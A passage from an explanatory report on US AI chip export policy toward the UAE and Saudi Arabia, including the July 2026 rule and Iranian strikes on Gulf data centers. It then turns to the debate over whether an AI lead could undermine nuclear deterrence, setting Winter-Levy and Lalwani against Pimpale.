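Under the reported terms, the UAE could buy 500,000 chips a year, and G42 would get a fifth of them. The table compares that share and the main Saudi and Emirati figures with the thresholds. It counts every chip as 2.5 H100-equivalents, Winter-Levy's figure for a GB200, so the totals would be lower if some of the chips were older.

| Order or approval | Chips | H100-equivalents | Result |
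|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's first order, May 2025 | 18,000 | 45,000 | Manageable |
| G42's reported share | 100,000 a year | 250,000 a year | Over 400,000 within two years |
| Humain's stated plan, November 2025 | 600,000 over three years | 1.5 million | About a million within two years |
| US approval for each company, November 2025 | 35,000 | 87,500 | Manageable |

G42's share for one year would have matched OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, which was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips in December 2025. But having the chips doesn't guarantee a leading model, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted that many buying countries are short of talent. Emirati professionals had told the CSIS delegation that local models performed poorly and that they used American ones at work.

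On the second test, they preferred several competing buyers to one state-backed company. A government could still pool the chips, but it would first have to take over and combine separate data centers. If a few companies got very large shipments, they wanted those companies to be subsidiaries or joint ventures of American firms, so that Washington could hold someone in the United States responsible.

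For security, they wanted buyers to cut financial ties with China, meet the US government's standard for contractors that handle unclassified data, and report regularly on where the chips were. Washington could best enforce such terms by threatening to withhold the next generation of chips.

The main concession they wanted was for Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors. They also suggested asking for an end to military exercises with China and the cancellation of any suspected Chinese military facilities in the UAE. They distrusted the promises of Gulf investment in the United States that the administration seemed to value most. Such promises often include projects already under way, and they thought trading large numbers of chips for "illusory investment commitments" would be a mistake.

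### Slow deliveries

After the repeal of the diffusion rule, Gulf orders still needed licenses under the 2023 rules. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. According to Just Security, the department attached security and reporting requirements. Humain received at least some chips that December. By July 2026, G42 had received only a first batch, of unknown size.

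In its first year, the policy stayed within the limits that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had called manageable. Officials shared some of their concerns, including the UAE's relationship with China and G42's reported ties to Huawei. But the administration hadn't adopted a cap, and the larger orders were still possible.

Demand may have been softening too. According to Just Security, most new Gulf deals involved applying existing AI, for example in banking and the oil industry, and Saudi officials had begun to stress applications over training new models even before the war with Iran.

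### Iranian strikes on data centers

In July 2025 Winter-Levy warned in *The Washington Post* that drones threatened data centers in the Gulf. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and data centers in Bahrain and the UAE were among the first targets of Iran's drones and missiles. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in July, when Iranian missiles hit its sites in Bahrain again after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt first stage of the Abu Dhabi campus, which G42 is developing with OpenAI and other American companies.

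The strikes support the warning about location, but they are not evidence of whether chips or access to them would reach China, which had been the main worry in Washington.

The war also threatens the UAE's main commercial advantage, which is speed. In the data-center model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues published in June 2026, a 100-megawatt site takes about 22 months to start running in the UAE and 24 in the United States, and the Emirati site is worth about 3.5 percent more over its life. Those figures leave out the war. They then tested two war scenarios:

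| Assumption or result | Shorter war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computers | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
| UAE returns compared with the US | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the prolonged war, the UAE falls from first to sixth of the ten countries. An 18-month delay alone would lower it only to fourth, so insurance and construction costs must account for much of the drop.

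Both scenarios may underestimate the cost of insurance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf had risen nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. If that is a yearly price, a company that insured a whole site would pay 5 percent of its value each year, five times the rate in the worse scenario. But companies might insure only part of a site, and prices may fall when the fighting stops. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call all of these estimates highly uncertain.

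Satellite images suggest that construction of the Stargate campus continued through the fighting, although the war has almost certainly slowed it. The Gulf still has cheap energy and governments eager to invest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concluded that the United States shouldn't rely only on Gulf autocracies for sites abroad, which would still allow some building there.

### The July 2026 rule

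On July 14, 2026, the Commerce Department published a rule that moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a favored category that includes longstanding NATO allies. Countries in that group can normally buy AI chips without a license. The UAE got a narrower version, according to the text in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). License-free chips can go only to these buyers:

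- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule doesn't mention the Defense Department at this step, although the department helps review ordinary license applications.

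Lawyers at Morgan Lewis therefore concluded in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the UAE. Just Security's writers, two of whom had worked on the data-center model in *The Compute Coalition*, thought the rule gave the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access". Both descriptions are fair, because the list is short but includes G42 and most of the largest American buyers, and the rule doesn't limit how many chips they can order.

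The objections in Just Security closely follow the tests from May 2025. American officials would lose the licenses' limits on Chinese remote use. They would also see less of what happened inside the data centers, making it harder to protect model weights from theft. The UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. Saudi Arabia, Israel and other countries would now ask for the same treatment.

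The Commerce Department justified the upgrade mainly by pointing to the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its help in the war with Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and its renewed promise to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. The department keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and its bans on particular users and uses still apply. It has also regained some control over Chinese remote access through the separate rule of November 2026. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had advised against accepting the kind of concession that the renewed investment promise represents.

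They might have welcomed one condition of G42's approval. The approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless the department renews it, and under the rule G42 and Core42 are expected to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which could satisfy the second test if control also moves to the United States. Morgan Lewis's lawyers note that the rule doesn't define "become U.S. companies," so the department could accept a change in shareholders that leaves Abu Dhabi in charge.

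Just Security also notes that before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoun bought a stake worth half a billion dollars in a cryptocurrency business that Trump's family had started with the family of Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy. The timing doesn't prove that the purchase affected the licenses. But the purchase has led many people to associate the chip sales with corruption, and a future administration could reverse the rule more easily than it could a treaty.

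### Saudi Arabia, Nvidia and Congress

The July rule did not help buyers in Saudi Arabia, who still need licenses. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity, starting before the end of the year. That is fewer chips than Washington approved for Humain in 2025 and a small fraction of the 600,000 the company said it wanted. An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If so, most of the capacity will serve an American company, which is closer to the arrangement Winter-Levy preferred.

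Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after a personal scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy. Winter-Levy told Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, that Huang's relationships with Gulf leaders would be hard to replace quickly. He expected Nvidia to honor its contracts but to check more carefully how customers use its chips, and to make "fewer splashy announcements of new deals". Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, thought Huang's departure would slow the relationship but not change its direction, because the G42 and Humain deals rest on agreements between governments. By then, those agreements had lasted through eight months of war and repeated strikes on data centers.

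The scandal also helped lawmakers who wanted tighter chip controls. In January a House committee had approved a bill that would let Congress review exports of advanced AI chips much as it reviews arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). The bill was mainly a response to Nvidia's sales to China. In November the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills, and Hancock reported a push to attach them to the annual defense bill. Congress was still considering stricter controls on December 3, according to *The Washington Sun*'s *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

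## Could a lead in AI overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent?

In his work on who should hold computing power, Winter-Levy assumes that a lead in AI is very valuable. But he and Nikita Lalwani, a lawyer who worked on technology competition with China at the White House, doubt that such a lead would let one nuclear power dictate to another. They expect nuclear deterrence to survive advances in AI, though they worry that governments will take dangerous steps to protect it.

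Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) set out the argument in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. They expanded on it in an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026).

The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get either country to do what it wants. This is a reason to doubt the popular claim that whoever wins the AI race will dominate everyone else. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state will run very large risks to protect its territory or its government.

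Even an intact nuclear arsenal doesn't deter every war. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. A country far ahead in AI could win many wars of that kind without disabling its rival's arsenal.

### Second-strike capability

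A state has a second-strike capability if it can suffer a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating nuclear strike. This depends on how many of its weapons would survive, so states hide, move or bury them. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. The United Kingdom relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks.

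An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also try to disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down any missiles its rival launches. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI would help with each of these, but not enough to make an attacker confident of escaping retaliation.

The first task is demanding. Suppose an attacker has 100 targets and a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each one.

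In practice, the failures would probably be linked. A single flaw in the tracking software could leave dozens of weapons intact. If the average success rate stayed at 99 percent, linked failures would make a perfect strike more likely but would also make a failed one much worse. The attacker also couldn't rehearse against the real targets, so it might not know whether its true success rate was 99 percent or 90. At 90 percent, the chance of complete success falls to about 1 in 38,000.

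### Submarines

Submarines are usually the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely works through seawater, so navies mostly listen for them. But submarines make very little noise, and commercial shipping is making the ocean louder. Winter-Levy says submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could combine faint signs of a submarine from many kinds of sensors, including sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field, and satellite radar that might spot a wake on the surface. Underwater drones could patrol large areas in coordination with satellites. The United States has the most to lose from better submarine detection, because it keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does.

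But software can't supply the sensors needed to track submarines. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most have limited endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances. An attacker would also have to place some sensors in waters where its rival could sabotage them. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay close to home, where their navies can protect them. A navy can also jam sensors or mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Missing even one submarine, which may carry as many as 200 warheads, could ruin the attack.

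Winter-Levy cites a paper in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy doesn't think the United States ever came close to a splendid first strike, but the Soviet Union was slow to fix this serious weakness.

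### Road-mobile launchers

AI has a better chance of finding missile trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them, and developers could use those images to train software to recognize the trucks. An attacker wouldn't need an exact location, because it could bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. The smaller that area, the fewer warheads it would need.

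The defending state has cheap ways to respond. It can hang nets over roads, build decoys, limit radio signals, move launchers under cloud cover or drive them faster. In open country, a truck traveling at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometers after half an hour. Doubling its speed quadruples that area, although a truck that has to stay on roads gains less. In a crisis, the state could also attack the satellites watching its launchers, but that would be much more provocative.

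AI would also help the side hiding its launchers. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that it may improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine" (cited in Lonergan, 2025, *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*). If so, an attacker with excellent software might find more launchers but still not know how many were real.

### Command and communications

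The American system for ordering a nuclear strike has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. AI could make it easier to track mobile command posts or attack satellites, but Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible danger and the hardest to assess. Even if a cyberattack only delayed retaliation, it might give the attacker time to find the remaining launchers and submarines.

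Some parts of these systems are safe even from an attacker that knows where they are. Bunkers 700 meters underground can survive a direct nuclear hit. States also use separate networks with different software, and can use AI to defend them. Hackers would probably need to stay inside a network for a long time, and if the other side detected them, it might think a nuclear attack was about to begin. That risk also means they couldn't safely test their malware on the real network.

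Even cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered them to retaliate if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch a response automatically if the country's leaders appeared to be gone.

### Missile defense

A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a defense has to detect the launch, predict the missile's path, distinguish real warheads from decoys and hit a warhead moving at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could speed up the tracking and help engineers design lighter, cheaper interceptors.

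Winter-Levy and Lalwani think attacking would still cost less than defending, because decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. A rival could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the software's training data. Winter-Levy says the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, or a bomb smuggled into the country.

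### How much certainty would a leader need?

Many nuclear scholars think that anything short of near certainty is useless, because even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy has long followed damage limitation instead, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy describes both views and says the choice between them is political. That choice matters a great deal for his argument, because in the example with 100 targets, one weapon survives on average, and a leader who accepted damage limitation might call that a success.

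He and Lalwani doubt that a president would take the gamble. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have found all of China's weapons, and launch hundreds of warheads on that basis. They also point out that the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union when only Americans had the bomb, partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate it. This history is encouraging but limited evidence, since the United States had few bombs for most of those years and couldn't have been sure of winning quickly.

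### Fast progress and fear

Their confidence depends on rivals having time to respond. If AI began to automate its own development, one country might gain new military abilities faster than others could adapt. Winter-Levy worries particularly about software that gets more out of intelligence a state already collects, because its rivals might not notice the improvement. They would be much more likely to notice a vast network of ocean sensors or a new missile shield. Even if AI advanced that quickly, he expects military bureaucracies to delay its use, since they would have to test the technology and rewrite their plans, but he doesn't claim to know how long the delay would last.

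A government that merely fears its weapons are becoming easier to find may also build more warheads, drive its launchers faster, let junior officers order a launch or cut steps before retaliation. Each measure makes the country harder to disarm but raises the risk of an accident or escalation. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are especially concerned about countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan. Goldstein and Salib add that more countries might build automatic "dead hand" systems.

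Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore want governments to bring AI experts into nuclear policy, check nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, and be careful about describing AI as a race to a decisive weapon. They also recommend keeping crisis channels open and continuing arms control talks. Those talks have become harder. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The center thinks agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other deals on AI or nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2026) notes that China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all said they won't integrate AI into key decisions about using nuclear weapons.

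### What if interceptors become cheaper than missiles?

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is much less confident that deterrence will hold. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) challenges Winter-Levy and Lalwani's main assumption, though it doesn't mention them. Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach, and that AI could cut the cost by automating most engineering.

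Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. A country that builds a missile shield then has to spend ten times as much as its rival, which can always overwhelm the shield by building more missiles. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the rival has to spend ten times as much as the defender. Without similar AI, the rival may be unable to afford enough missiles to keep its deterrent.

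Making the interceptor in Pimpale's example 100 times cheaper would take more than cheap office work. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up between about half and 70 percent of spending. Removing all of that spending would make a rocket only two to three times cheaper. He expects further savings from automating engineering work in production and making components cheaper, which is possible but harder to predict.

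Pimpale also imagines an easier attack than the one Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe. In his longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the attack comes without warning in peacetime, when missile trucks are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. Missiles fired from nearby submarines could arrive in under ten minutes. The attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea, using satellites and underwater drones. It wouldn't need to destroy every target, because its shield would stop any missiles that survived.

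Current American missile defenses couldn't overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to about 96 percent, if the attempts were independent, but the interceptors would run out after 11 warheads.

Pimpale proposes putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion, half to build them and half to launch them. That leaves out the cost of running and replacing them, but a country that spends over $800 billion a year on defense could afford even several times as much. The interceptors would hit missiles soon after launch, before they release their warheads, which would make decoy warheads much less useful.

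Most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. Pimpale assumes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, and that stopping ten fired together from the same place takes 100,000. Even at his low interceptor prices, each extra missile in the salvo would cost the attacker about $2 billion to stop, or 2,000 times the price of the missile in his example. The shield is affordable only if the first strike leaves very few missiles to stop, so the attacker still has to find nearly all the submarines.

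The disagreement is therefore largely about time. Pimpale thinks a country with a large enough AI lead could build these systems in two to five years, probably in the 2030s, and counter each of its rival's defenses faster than the rival could invent new ones. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the rival to see the construction and respond with measures that don't require advanced AI. Pimpale accepts that tunnels and decoys are fairly quick to build, and that physical experiments could limit how much AI speeds up engineering. But he suggests that an attacker might disguise weapons in orbit, for example as data centers.

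Winter-Levy and Lalwani don't appear to have answered Pimpale. Their interview came out three months before his article, and although they allowed that AI might make interceptors cheaper, they didn't consider whether interceptors could cost less than the missiles they stop. Pimpale shares their worry about what states might do out of fear. He expects states to build more weapons and shorten their decision times before anyone has finished a shield, and thinks some might attack the data centers and chip factories behind a rival's AI.
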